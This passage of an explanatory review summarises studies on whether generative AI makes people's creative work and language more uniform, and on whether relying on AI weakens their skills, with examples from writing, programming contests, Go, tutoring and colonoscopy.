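A chatbot can also influence people without arguing with them, by giving many of them the same ideas. Suppose ten writers are each writing a short story. Alone, they think of ten different plots, and readers would rate their stories 5 out of 10 on average. If they all ask a chatbot for help, it offers them the same three plots, which are better than most of their own. The average rating rises to 6, so every writer may well have gained, but the group now has only three plots. Even if the writers divide as evenly as possible, four share one plot and three share each of the others. That means 12 of the 45 possible pairs of writers have the same plot, compared with none when they worked alone.

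No writer has a reason to avoid the chatbot, because each sees only her own story, which has improved. But people who read all ten stories get less variety. The loss grows with the size of the group, since 1,000 writers using this chatbot would still produce only three plots, while 1,000 writers working alone might produce hundreds.

Chatbots' suggestions partly overlap, even when different companies make the chatbots. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett gave the same tests of verbal creativity to 22 commercial chatbots and 102 people. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that individual chatbots did about as well as the average person or slightly better, but their answers were more alike than people's. Writers who use different chatbots might therefore still end up with similar plots.

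### Better stories, less variety

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) tested this by having 293 people each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. About a third worked alone, another third could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and the rest could ask for up to five. Almost nine in ten of those who could get ideas asked for at least one. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing which writers had been able to use AI.

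The researchers also turned each story into an embedding, like those of the Spotify songs, and measured how close it was to the average of the other stories in its group. The table shows the changes compared with people who worked alone. "Usefulness" means how well the story suited young readers and how likely it was to make a publishable book.

| Measure | One AI idea | Up to five AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
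| Novelty | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to the group's other stories (0 to 100) | +0.87 points | +0.72 points |

The similarity scores of the unaided stories spanned only 8.1 points, so the increases of less than one point were about a tenth of that range. Offering writers five AI ideas instead of one improved their stories more but barely reduced the convergence. The stories of writers with access to AI were also about 5% closer to the AI's ideas than the unaided stories were, which suggests that the ideas had anchored the writers.

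Most of the gain in quality went to less creative writers. Before starting, everyone took a quick creativity test, which asked them to list ten words as different from one another as possible. When low scorers could use up to five AI ideas, their novelty ratings rose by 10.7%, which put them roughly level with the best scorers. High scorers gained very little.

Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each person acts sensibly but the group loses something. In *The Hidden Cost of AI-Assisted Creativity* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East), they and their colleagues report the same pattern in caption contests and collaborative storytelling.

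Unusually, writers in the original experiment could request ideas but couldn't discuss them or ask for stranger ones. Participants in such studies may also have little reason to be original. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) points out that some may accept the AI's first suggestion to finish quickly, whereas a novelist has to stand out from other novelists.

Later experiments have mostly found convergence too. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (De Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 61 effect sizes from 19 studies comparing people working with and without AI. The average effect was fairly small (d = 0.334). If similarity scores follow a bell curve, an average AI-assisted score is higher than about 63% of unassisted ones. Publication bias, the tendency of journals to prefer striking results, didn't explain the effect.

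The effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker in very open-ended exercises, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. A defined problem probably has fewer sensible answers, so people may rely more on the ones the AI suggests. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found a small loss of variety outside the laboratory, in comparisons of essays and artworks published before and after AI tools became common. That finding rests on few studies, and the whole analysis covers mostly text and hardly any music.

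### Letting AI write, or asking its advice

How much AI makes people's writing and ideas alike probably depends on how much of the work they give it. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to use however they liked. Of these, 28 wrote most of the essay themselves and used the model only for information or advice, or not at all. The others had it write much of the text.

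The heavy users' essays were very similar to each other and unlike any that people wrote without AI. They contained about half as many pronouns, because they drew less on personal experience. The share of essays that took neither side was 68.9% higher than in the group without AI. Heavy users felt their essays were less creative and much less in their own voice, but they were as satisfied with them as the people who worked without AI. People who took only advice from AI wrote essays that resembled the unaided ones, and they felt they had kept their own voice.

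The participants chose how to use the model, so this result doesn't establish that asking it for advice is safe and having it write the essay isn't. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness may be more likely to let a chatbot write the essay, and might also have taken neither side if they had written it themselves. A better test would randomly assign some people to use the model only for advice.

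Abdulhai and colleagues avoided this problem in a second study by starting from identical drafts. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 students had written essays about self-driving cars and revised them after an expert's feedback. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The students' revisions were small and took the essays in various directions, but the models made larger changes that moved the essays in a common direction, even when told only to correct the grammar.

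One student had argued that America might not be ready for self-driving cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". When Anthropic's Claude Haiku corrected the grammar, it reversed this reason, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but kept the student's conclusion. A student who read the edited version carefully might have changed it back. The study did not include a step for students to review the edits, so it measures how models change a text, not what people end up submitting.

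### Do ideas converge, or only words?

Texts can be similar in wording without being similar in ideas, and vice versa. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) separated the two by studying 61,565 computer programs that people submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where entrants in each contest compete to solve the same machine-learning problem.

The title refers to the number 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Programmers often use 42 as a random seed, a starting number that makes a program's random choices repeatable, though almost any other number would do. Among submissions that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 to 92% by May 2026.

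Burtch measured similarity in wording by comparing the programs' text, and similarity in approach by using an embedding model built for code. He first checked that the model placed programs with the same method close together even if their variables had different names. Since ChatGPT's release, programs in the same contest have become more alike in wording, but he found no significant change in how similar their approaches are. The pattern was the same among people who had competed before ChatGPT, so an influx of beginners can't explain it. Programs converged most in routine matters, such as variable names and the commands for loading data, but not in the choice of machine-learning algorithm.

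Burtch thinks the difference lies in what people delegate. A contestant tells the AI assistant which algorithm she wants, but she doesn't care what it calls the variables. Contestants' code therefore drifts towards the assistant's defaults only in the choices they leave to it. This resembles the model by Castro and colleagues, in which people accept a default when explaining what they want isn't worth the effort.

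In Kaggle contests where more of the code looked AI-written, people's approaches were slightly more similar, though this association was about half as strong as the one for wording. Approaches may converge more in writing, because most writing tasks don't give people as good a reason to find a better method than everyone else's.

Delegating writing to AI can also affect the ideas in it. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025) reports an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote short pieces about a favourite food, a favourite festival or holiday, and a public figure, plus an email asking for leave. Just over half of the participants saw suggestions from GPT-4o whenever they paused. The most common suggestions included pizza and sushi in the food task and Christmas in the festival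 task.

The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 without AI suggestions and 0.54 with them, where 1 is the maximum (d = 0.44). Texts from the same country also became more alike, but by less. The researchers compared texts written with AI in one country with texts written without it in the other. AI moved Indian writing towards unaided American writing (d = 0.22) more than it moved American writing towards unaided Indian writing (d = 0.12).

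The Indian texts also lost detail. One person who wrote about the festival of Diwali without AI described worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one who used the suggestions wrote about family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Someone writing about biryani without AI mentioned a Malabar recipe with nutmeg and lemon pickle, while someone who used AI praised the dish's "rich flavors and spices". The researchers selected these examples, but the effect also appeared in the emails, where people had little opportunity to mention their culture. A program that guessed whether an Indian or an American had written an email was right 83% of the time when the writers didn't use AI and 60% of the time when they did, and better grammar didn't explain the convergence.

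Timing may explain the difference from Kaggle. Contestants there usually have a plan before they ask for code. Someone who pauses after typing "My favourite food is" gets a suggested answer before she has decided what to say, so she can leave the idea to the AI as easily as the wording.

### AI's favourite words in news and speech

Experiments can't show whether AI has already changed how whole populations use language, so researchers count words. In *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, Juzek (2026) first identified the words a GPT model overuses. The model completed up to 100,000 half-sentences from news stories in each language, and Juzek compared its endings with the original ones. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the human ones. Verbs with roughly that meaning were overused in 24 of the 34 languages.

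Juzek then counted how often the 20 words the model most overuses in each language appeared in real news. Between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, they became more common in 26 of the 34 languages. Across all 34, their frequency rose by an average of 15.1%, while that of words the model and people use equally often fell by 4.5%. With the 50 most overused words instead of 20, the average rise was 9.9%. The 20-word results ranged from +89% in Romanian to −33% in Persian. Juzek could not correct for changes in the archive's mix of news sites over time, so the overall pattern is more reliable than the figure for any one language.

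We can't tell from these counts whether a journalist pasted in a chatbot's sentence or has read so much AI text that she now writes "emphasize" herself. Only in the second case has the journalist herself changed. Direct use of AI is common in some fields. The review *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites an estimate that researchers used a language model on at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts from 2024.

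Speech shows changes in people better than writing does, since few people consult a chatbot while talking. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, in which words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. The researchers compared this rise with a synthetic control, an estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT, and concluded that ChatGPT had caused it. But podcasters and academics often prepare what they say, and some may have used AI to do so.

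*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found that most of the words associated with AI had become moderately more common in unscripted speech, but "delve" showed no significant rise. Many of the words were already spreading before 2022, and the study did not estimate how speech would have changed without AI. According to the paper, firm evidence of AI's influence would require tracking individual speakers over time and recording how much AI language they encounter.

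A fashion for certain words can also pass quickly. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 14,262 papers from the largest conference on human-computer interaction, from 1982 to 2026. Typical AI words spiked around 2024 and then faded. Researchers may have started to delete words that readers recognise as signs of AI, or newer models may use them less. Papers began to share more phrasing in 2021, before ChatGPT, but the overlap was back to its historical level by 2026. Overall, the vocabulary became more varied.

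### When people stop using AI

Researchers can test whether people's work stays more alike after they stop using AI by giving them a new task without it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, followed 61 university students for a week. Each day, the students listed unusual uses for an everyday object and proposed improvements to a product. About half used ChatGPT from the second day to the sixth. Everyone worked without ChatGPT on the first and last days, and in a follow-up after a month.

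The students with ChatGPT had better ideas while using it, but they lost most of this advantage when it was taken away. A month after the experiment, their ideas were still more alike than the other group's, with an average similarity of 0.39 compared with 0.33. On the first day, the averages were 0.35 in the ChatGPT group and 0.36 in the other.

If this result holds up, it is worrying, because the students kept the drawback of using ChatGPT but lost the benefit. But the sample was small, and comparing every student's answers with every other's can make a chance difference look more certain than it is. The paper's text also reports no significant difference in novelty at the follow-up, while one of its tables shows one. The students may have kept only the style of ChatGPT's lists, and similar phrasing would raise the similarity score even if the ideas were different.

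*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (2024) reports a larger but much shorter experiment, in which 460 people thought of creative uses for objects such as a tyre or a bottle. For the first three objects, one group saw a list of GPT-4o's ideas, another saw strategies for coming up with ideas, and a third had no help. Everyone then played the video game Snake for a minute and, without help, thought of uses for a new object.

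The lists of ideas had no clear lasting effect. But people who had seen the strategies later produced ideas that were more alike as a group, and less original, than those of people who had had no help. The strategies had this effect even though they leave more of the thinking to the person. People can carry a strategy over to the next task, whereas an idea for using a tyre is little help with a bottle.

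The strategies came from SCAMPER, a brainstorming technique that is older than chatbots, so a printed checklist might have had the same effect. The experiment didn't test this. Teachers also give whole classes the same method, but a popular chatbot can give it to millions of people. De Rooij and Biskjaer also found signs in other studies that convergence continues after people stop using AI, but they describe this evidence as preliminary.

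### Can people use AI and stay different?

One way to reduce this similarity is to make the models' output more varied. Dolan reports that when Wenger and Kenett increased the randomness with which chatbots pick each word, the chatbots produced nonsensical sentences. Changing how developers train models may work better. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, the evidence suggests that models overuse words like "delve" because of preference tuning, which trains them on people's ratings of their responses, so models might write with more variety if raters rewarded it.

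Users can also give more specific instructions. In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had an OpenAI model rewrite each of 1,375 student essays under three instructions, ranging from a simple request for improvement to detailed advice on structure. The variance in how well the essays' parts fitted together was 70–78% lower in the rewritten essays than in the originals. The rewritten essays varied more in how many perspectives they considered, and specific instructions also made them vary more in the depth of their arguments.

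Some of the lost variety may be harmless, because badly organised essays may simply have improved. The gains are also uncertain, since two essays can differ in depth and still make the same argument. No students took part in the rewriting, so the study can't show whether they would give such instructions or accept the results.

Expertise may help too. *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) compared 50 professional artists with 49 other people of similar education. Everyone saw a picture and wrote instructions for an image generator, first to copy the picture and later to make something as different from it as possible. The artists did better at both tasks, even though they could use only words. They had also used AI more, but their advantage suggests that people with trained judgement can get less obvious images from a generator.

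The researchers measured how far each image was from the original picture, not how far the artists' images were from one another. The study therefore doesn't show that artists avoid convergence, because all 50 could have departed from the picture in the same way. GPT-4o, writing its own instructions for the generator, did slightly better than the average artist at making something different, but didn't beat the best people.

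### What happened in Go

Professional players of the board game Go are the best-documented case of experts learning from AI over several years. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and professionals soon began to study with similar programs. For *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, which plays better than any human, to estimate how each move affected the player's chances of winning compared with the best move available.

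The quality of Go play had hardly changed in 66 years, but it rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory. Play also became more novel. In each game, the researchers found the first move that made the sequence of moves different from any earlier game in their records. That move had been coming later and later as the records grew, but after 2016 it came earlier.

Players did more than memorise the programs' moves. About 60% of their moves differed from KataGo's choice, and those moves also got better. Players also improved after move 20, when almost every game has reached a position no one has seen before.

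Other evidence suggests that Go has become less varied. *Opening strategies in the Game of Go from feudalism to superhuman AI* analysed over 118,000 games and found that openings have recently become less diverse, although they now change faster. AI may not be the only cause, because the decline coincided with a shift from many small groups of players to a few large ones. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals now train every day by replicating AI moves instead of developing their own style, and that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time. That figure alone is poor evidence of copying, because Shin et al. found that about 40% of moves in game records going back to 1950 matched the choice of KataGo, a Go AI.

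Play in Go can become more novel and less varied at the same time, because novelty is difference from past games and variety is difference among current ones. If ten players give up ten old openings for the same new one, each is doing something new, but the group has gone from ten openings to one. The same thing happened to the ten writers, but Go players can find out whether the shared choice is better by seeing who wins.

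## Does relying on generated work weaken people's abilities?

Professional Go players study with AI but compete without it, so every tournament tests their unaided ability. Most people who write, draw or program with AI never take such a test and have little reason to. Their finished work may get better every year whether their unaided ability improves, declines or stays the same.

### Never learned, lost or left unused

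Suppose three songwriters let an AI generator write their verses. Carla started using it at sixteen and never learned to write a verse. Ruth could write verses two years ago but no longer can. Dev still can, but he would rather work on the melody. Their songs may sound equally good, and a record of how often they use the generator would look the same for all three. But to write their own verses, Carla would need lessons, Ruth might need a few weeks of practice, and Dev would need only a reason to do it.

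All three cases would usually be called "deskilling", but the word fits only Ruth, whose skill faded because she stopped using it. Carla missed the practice that builds skill, which is writing bad verses, noticing what is wrong with them and trying again. Dev made a choice, and whether it was a bad one depends on how he spends the evening.

Cognitive offloading is psychologists' term for using a tool, such as a notebook or calculator, to reduce the mental work of a task. If Dev offloads his verses for long enough, he may end up like Ruth. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a possible "cognitive debt cycle", in which delegating work to AI makes students less able to work alone, so they delegate more. Choudhuri and colleagues proposed the cycle after surveying 299 science and engineering students. A survey can't easily show whether the delegating or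 the difficulty comes first, because students who already find a subject hard also have more reason to delegate.

Data on how people use AI don't settle the matter either. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that such data mostly show people applying skills they already have, and reveal little about whether newcomers are acquiring any. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed software engineers and found that they read documentation less when they use AI, and learn fewer new programming languages or learn them more superficially. The paper suggests that they are getting better at designing software and directing AI agents instead. Some of these engineers may be like Carla and others like Dev, but the survey doesn't show which are which.

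### Practising with the answers available

An experiment in Turkish high schools shows that students' work with AI can be a misleading guide to what they have learned. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) divided nearly a thousand students into three groups for maths practice. One group used GPT-4 with little modification, and another used a version that gave teacher-designed hints but withheld the answers. The third practised without AI. All three groups then took an exam without AI.

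According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, students with the unrestricted chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, then scored 17% worse on the exam. Students with the guarded tutor solved 127% more practice problems but did no better on the exam than those without AI. A teacher who saw only the practice sessions would have thought both chatbots were helping students learn, especially the guarded one.

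According to *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, a summary on a Stanford University website, the researchers think students used the unrestricted chatbot as a "crutch". The guarded tutor largely prevented this harm. But *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) rightly warns that a tutor can prevent harm without improving learning.

Experienced adults can fail to learn a skill in the same way. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All had used Python for at least a year, but none had used Trio. Half could ask GPT-4o for help, including complete solutions. On a later quiz without AI, this half scored 4.15 points lower than the other half, out of 27 (d = 0.74). They also were not clearly faster at the tasks, partly because some spent up to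 11 minutes writing questions to the AI.

The gap was widest on debugging questions, which ask people to find and explain errors in code. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them, which is probably how they learned. Nobody knew Trio beforehand, so the experiment doesn't show whether AI weakens skills people already have. The researchers also paid a flat fee and told everyone to work as fast as possible, which may have encouraged people to copy answers. In a pilot on another recruitment platform, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway.

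Both experiments were short, but some longer-term evidence comes from ordinary studying. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with tutoring software over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on the kinds of problems AI can easily do for them, and they later did worse on supervised questions about what they remembered.

### Giving up sooner

AI can also affect how hard people try after they lose access to it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, recruited 1,222 Americans for three randomised trials, two with fraction problems and one with reading comprehension. Some participants had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could type "answer?" and copy the reply. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the AI without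 warning and gave everyone the same three final problems.

| Trial | People analysed | Solved: had AI before | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had AI before | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but participants with AI could meet this threshold by copying its answers. This excluded 43 of the 163 people without AI but only 6 of the 191 with it. The second trial tested everyone's ability before the AI appeared, and the gap in problems solved shrank to d = 0.20. In that trial, the difference in how often people skipped problems could have been due to chance.

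People don't forget how to subtract fractions in fifteen minutes, so the fall in problems solved must have other causes. Participants received the same fee whatever they did, so those who had been copying answers may not have felt like doing the last three problems themselves. The table suggests that this is part of the explanation. In each trial, the increase in skipping was about half as large as the fall in problems solved, so skipping could account for up to half of that fall. The rest presumably came from missed practice or less careful work.

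Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for why people give up. One is that after an AI has solved several problems in seconds, two minutes of unaided work may feel unreasonably long. The other is that people who never struggle with a problem alone don't discover what they can do. The experiments didn't test either explanation. They also measured the effect only straight away, so it might fade within hours or last through years of daily use.

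### Can experts lose a skill they already have?

To show that someone has lost a skill, researchers have to measure it before and after. The best-known attempt comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such a system on some days but not others. It compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with examinations done without AI in the three months after.

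The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations. Adjusting for patients' age and sex didn't remove the difference.

Other things had changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may look less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Randomised trials had led people to expect AI to raise detection by about eight percentage points. Either the doctors' skills had declined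 so much that AI couldn't make up for it, or something about the patients or the workload had changed.

A Norwegian trial planned in advance found no such decline (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before the period with AI and 27.2% after. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9% before, 39.5% with AI and 36.3% after. Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group had clearly got better or worse.

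The Norwegian results make a loss as large as the Polish one look unlikely, though a smaller loss remains possible. It may also matter that the Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians stopped using it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who expect help become less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the Polish doctors may have been paying less attention on days without AI rather than losing the ability to see adenomas, and their detection rate might recover if they stopped using AI permanently. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it.

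### The brain-activity study

The most widely discussed study of AI and thinking, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), used scalp sensors to record the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays over three sessions. One group of 18 used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third had no tools. ChatGPT users showed the weakest connections between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble quoting from them. In a fourth session, 18 participants switched conditions. Those who moved from ChatGPT to writing alone still showed some signs of lower engagement, which the researchers called "cognitive debt".

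Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Comment on* that the study needed about 159 participants to detect a medium-sized effect reliably. Some comparisons between essay topics used only two to four essays per group. The study's researchers could have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain data, and their paper doesn't make clear how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests produce. The paper also reports one result from the fourth session in opposite directions in two places. In one frequency band, the critics counted more connections in ChatGPT users than in people working alone.

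The behavioural results have a simpler explanation than cognitive debt. People have trouble quoting sentences they didn't write, and they reasonably feel little ownership of them. The search-engine group also relied on a tool, but they quoted their essays as well as the group without tools did. The study is some evidence that people think less about an essay while ChatGPT helps to write it, but much weaker evidence about whether they became worse writers.

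### When people learn more with AI

Several experiments have found that people given AI later scored higher without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Half could use any AI tool, and about 70% of them did. On a test without AI straight afterwards, students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher (an effect size of 0.28) than the others, who averaged 56.3% correct. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and the new essays they wrote without AI were also somewhat better.

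Both later differences were just small enough that they could be chance. Some of the immediate gain may also have come from cheating, because students allowed AI were more likely to break the rules on the first test. Leaving out those who admitted it cut the effect size from 0.28 to 0.15. No one broke the rules on the test a week later, so cheating there can't explain the gain that remained then.

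These students couldn't use AI to finish early and leave, as people can at home. Most used the full 35 minutes, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes describe a study by Strömberg and colleagues of Chinese secondary students, in which the students who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the drop in exam scores associated with AI. AI users who spent as long on homework as students without AI scored the same. Some of AI's effect on learning may therefore depend on whether people use the time it saves to learn more.

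AI-generated teaching material can also help people learn. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) randomly assigned 274 people to receive maths hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors or no hints. Only the ChatGPT group clearly learned more than the group without hints, although the difference between the two hint groups could have been due to chance. In a physics course, students learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning class, at least in the short term. Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 across 14 other experiments. Many of those experiments used specially designed tutors, so the average may not apply to students doing homework with an ordinary chatbot.

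AI can also help people at work learn, but not always the ones who most need it. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which, after using an AI drafting assistant, senior patent lawyers wrote better without AI, while junior ones didn't. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to notice what was good about its suggestions. But in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), adults solved a workplace problem and then explained its cause without AI, and those with less education kept some of what they had gained from AI.

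All of these experiments compare AI with other ways of doing the same task. But many people who make pictures or songs with a generator would otherwise have made nothing. A man who can't draw and makes a birthday card with an image generator loses no practice unless he would otherwise have drawn one by hand. He may also decide to learn. Students allowed to use AI in Contractor and Reyes's experiment enjoyed the task 11% more, and people tend to keep doing things they enjoy. It is not known whether generators lead many people to take up drawing or songwriting, or satisfy them enough that they never start.

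### Is AI just another calculator?

Someone who uses a calculator for long division may get slower at doing it by hand without losing anything she cares about, as long as she has a calculator within reach and notices when she mistypes a number. If relying on AI to write verse or code were always like this, most of the resulting loss of skill would be harmless.

Liu and colleagues reply that some skills help people learn others. A student who can't handle fractions will struggle with algebra, even if she never has to work out a fraction by hand as an adult. This is a good reason to protect some skills, but we can't tell from it which ones. Writing a verse may teach Carla something she needs to write a whole song, while tuning a guitar by ear may not.

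A calculator also leaves more of the work to a student than a chatbot does. She still has to read the problem, decide what to calculate and enter the numbers. A chatbot can take the problem as written and return a finished answer, so she can skip the reasoning as well as the arithmetic. Evidence that calculators did little harm would therefore be only partly reassuring about chatbots.

### What separates gains from losses

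In the programming experiment, how people used AI seemed to matter more than whether they had it. Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted nearly all the AI users into six groups.

| How they used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write the code and pasted it in | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then delegated everything | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
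| Repeatedly asked AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The people who pasted in code and then asked about it understood far more at the end than those who only pasted. One group had two people and the other had four, so the difference could easily be luck. People also chose how to use the AI, and curious programmers probably ask more questions and learn more whatever tools they have.

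The second fraction trial shows how large such differences between people can be. Participants who said they used AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who said they asked it for hints solved 76%. The 12% who said they hadn't used AI solved 89%, compared with 77% for the group that never had access to it. The AI can hardly have improved the fraction skills of people who said they didn't use it, so the groups probably differed from the start in ways that the short pretest missed.

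Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly steer people towards one way of using the same AI. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments. Steering raised later scores in four, by 0.13 to 0.78, including the Turkish experiment, in which students with the guarded tutor did better than those with the unrestricted chatbot. In the other two, a tutor that guided students step by step did no better than ChatGPT, and written advice led students to paste in fewer questions but didn't raise their exam scores. People can ignore written advice, but it is hard for them to avoid taking notes by hand or working through a set sequence of prompts once a teacher requires it.

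Trying a task before asking for help is another promising approach. It can show people what they don't understand, so they know what to look for in an explanation. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) had undergraduates attempt problems with adaptive AI support before being taught the material, then randomly assigned them to different kinds of practice over seven weeks. The pretest seemed to improve early understanding, but how much students retained depended on how the later practice was organised. Because all the students took the pretest, the random assignment tested only the kinds of practice, not the value of trying first.

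The essay study contains a similar hint. In its fourth session, people who got ChatGPT after writing their earlier essays alone remembered their work better than regular ChatGPT users did. However, they were returning to topics they had already written about, which would help anyone's memory.

### Do people notice what is happening to them?

People who overestimate their own ability have little reason to practise, but at least some people notice a drawback to relying on AI. Most of the software developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) said that learning with AI tends to be shallower than learning by reading and trial and error, and one sometimes felt that "without AI, you wouldn't be doing so well".

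Studies have found mixed results on how accurately people judge AI's effect on their learning. In the programming experiment, participants without AI said they had learned more, and they were right. In Contractor and Reyes's study, undergraduates allowed to use AI thought it had raised their scores a week later by 3.0 points, close to the measured effect of 3.9. Those not allowed to use it thought it would have raised their scores by 25.5 points. People who overestimate AI this much may give up too easily on working without it.

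But the students who had AI didn't feel they knew more about the topic than the others, although they scored higher. In another study that Contractor and Reyes cite, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them 19% slower. Today's tools are better and might well have sped the programmers up, but the study is still a reason not to rely on people's own reports.

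### Can people still tell good work from bad?

People who use AI to make things for them still have to decide which result to keep. A songwriter might ask for twenty choruses and choose one. If people learn to judge choruses by writing them, her choices should get worse as her writing does, because she will forget how to fix a weak line. But she also compares more choruses in a week than she used to write in a year, which could train her ear.

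The programming quiz is the closest thing to a test of this. Its debugging questions measured whether people could find what was wrong with code, and people who had used AI did worst on those. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a paper about AI-assisted programming, also cites evidence that non-experts lack the background to judge what AI contributes. These findings suggest that people who never learn to make something may be poor at checking it, but they don't show that people who already have good judgement lose it when they stop making things. Both findings are also about code, which either works or fails, so they may not apply to something like a song's chorus.

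There seems to be almost no direct evidence on whether relying on generated work weakens people's abilities in prose, drawing or music. Trained artists in the study by Eisenmann and colleagues got more out of an image generator than other people did, but the study didn't compare artists who kept drawing with artists who had stopped for a year to see whether stopping weakened their judgement. The many experiments in which people rate AI poems and pictures measure what people like at one moment, so they can't show whether people's judgement has improved or declined.

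To test this properly, researchers might recruit 200 amateur songwriters and randomly assign half to generate all their lyrics with AI for six months while the others wrote their own. Everyone would judge the same set of unfamiliar songs before and after the six months. It would be hard to decide what counts as a correct judgement. If the AI group came to rate conventional choruses more highly, its members might have become worse judges or just come to like that kind of chorus.

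Some questions have right answers, such as which of two choruses copies an older song, or which verse contradicts the one before it. If songwriters became worse at answering these, they would have lost some ability to judge, whether or not their taste had changed. The researchers could also pay for correct answers, in case the songwriters could still hear the difference but had stopped listening for it.

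## Can generated content change people's values?

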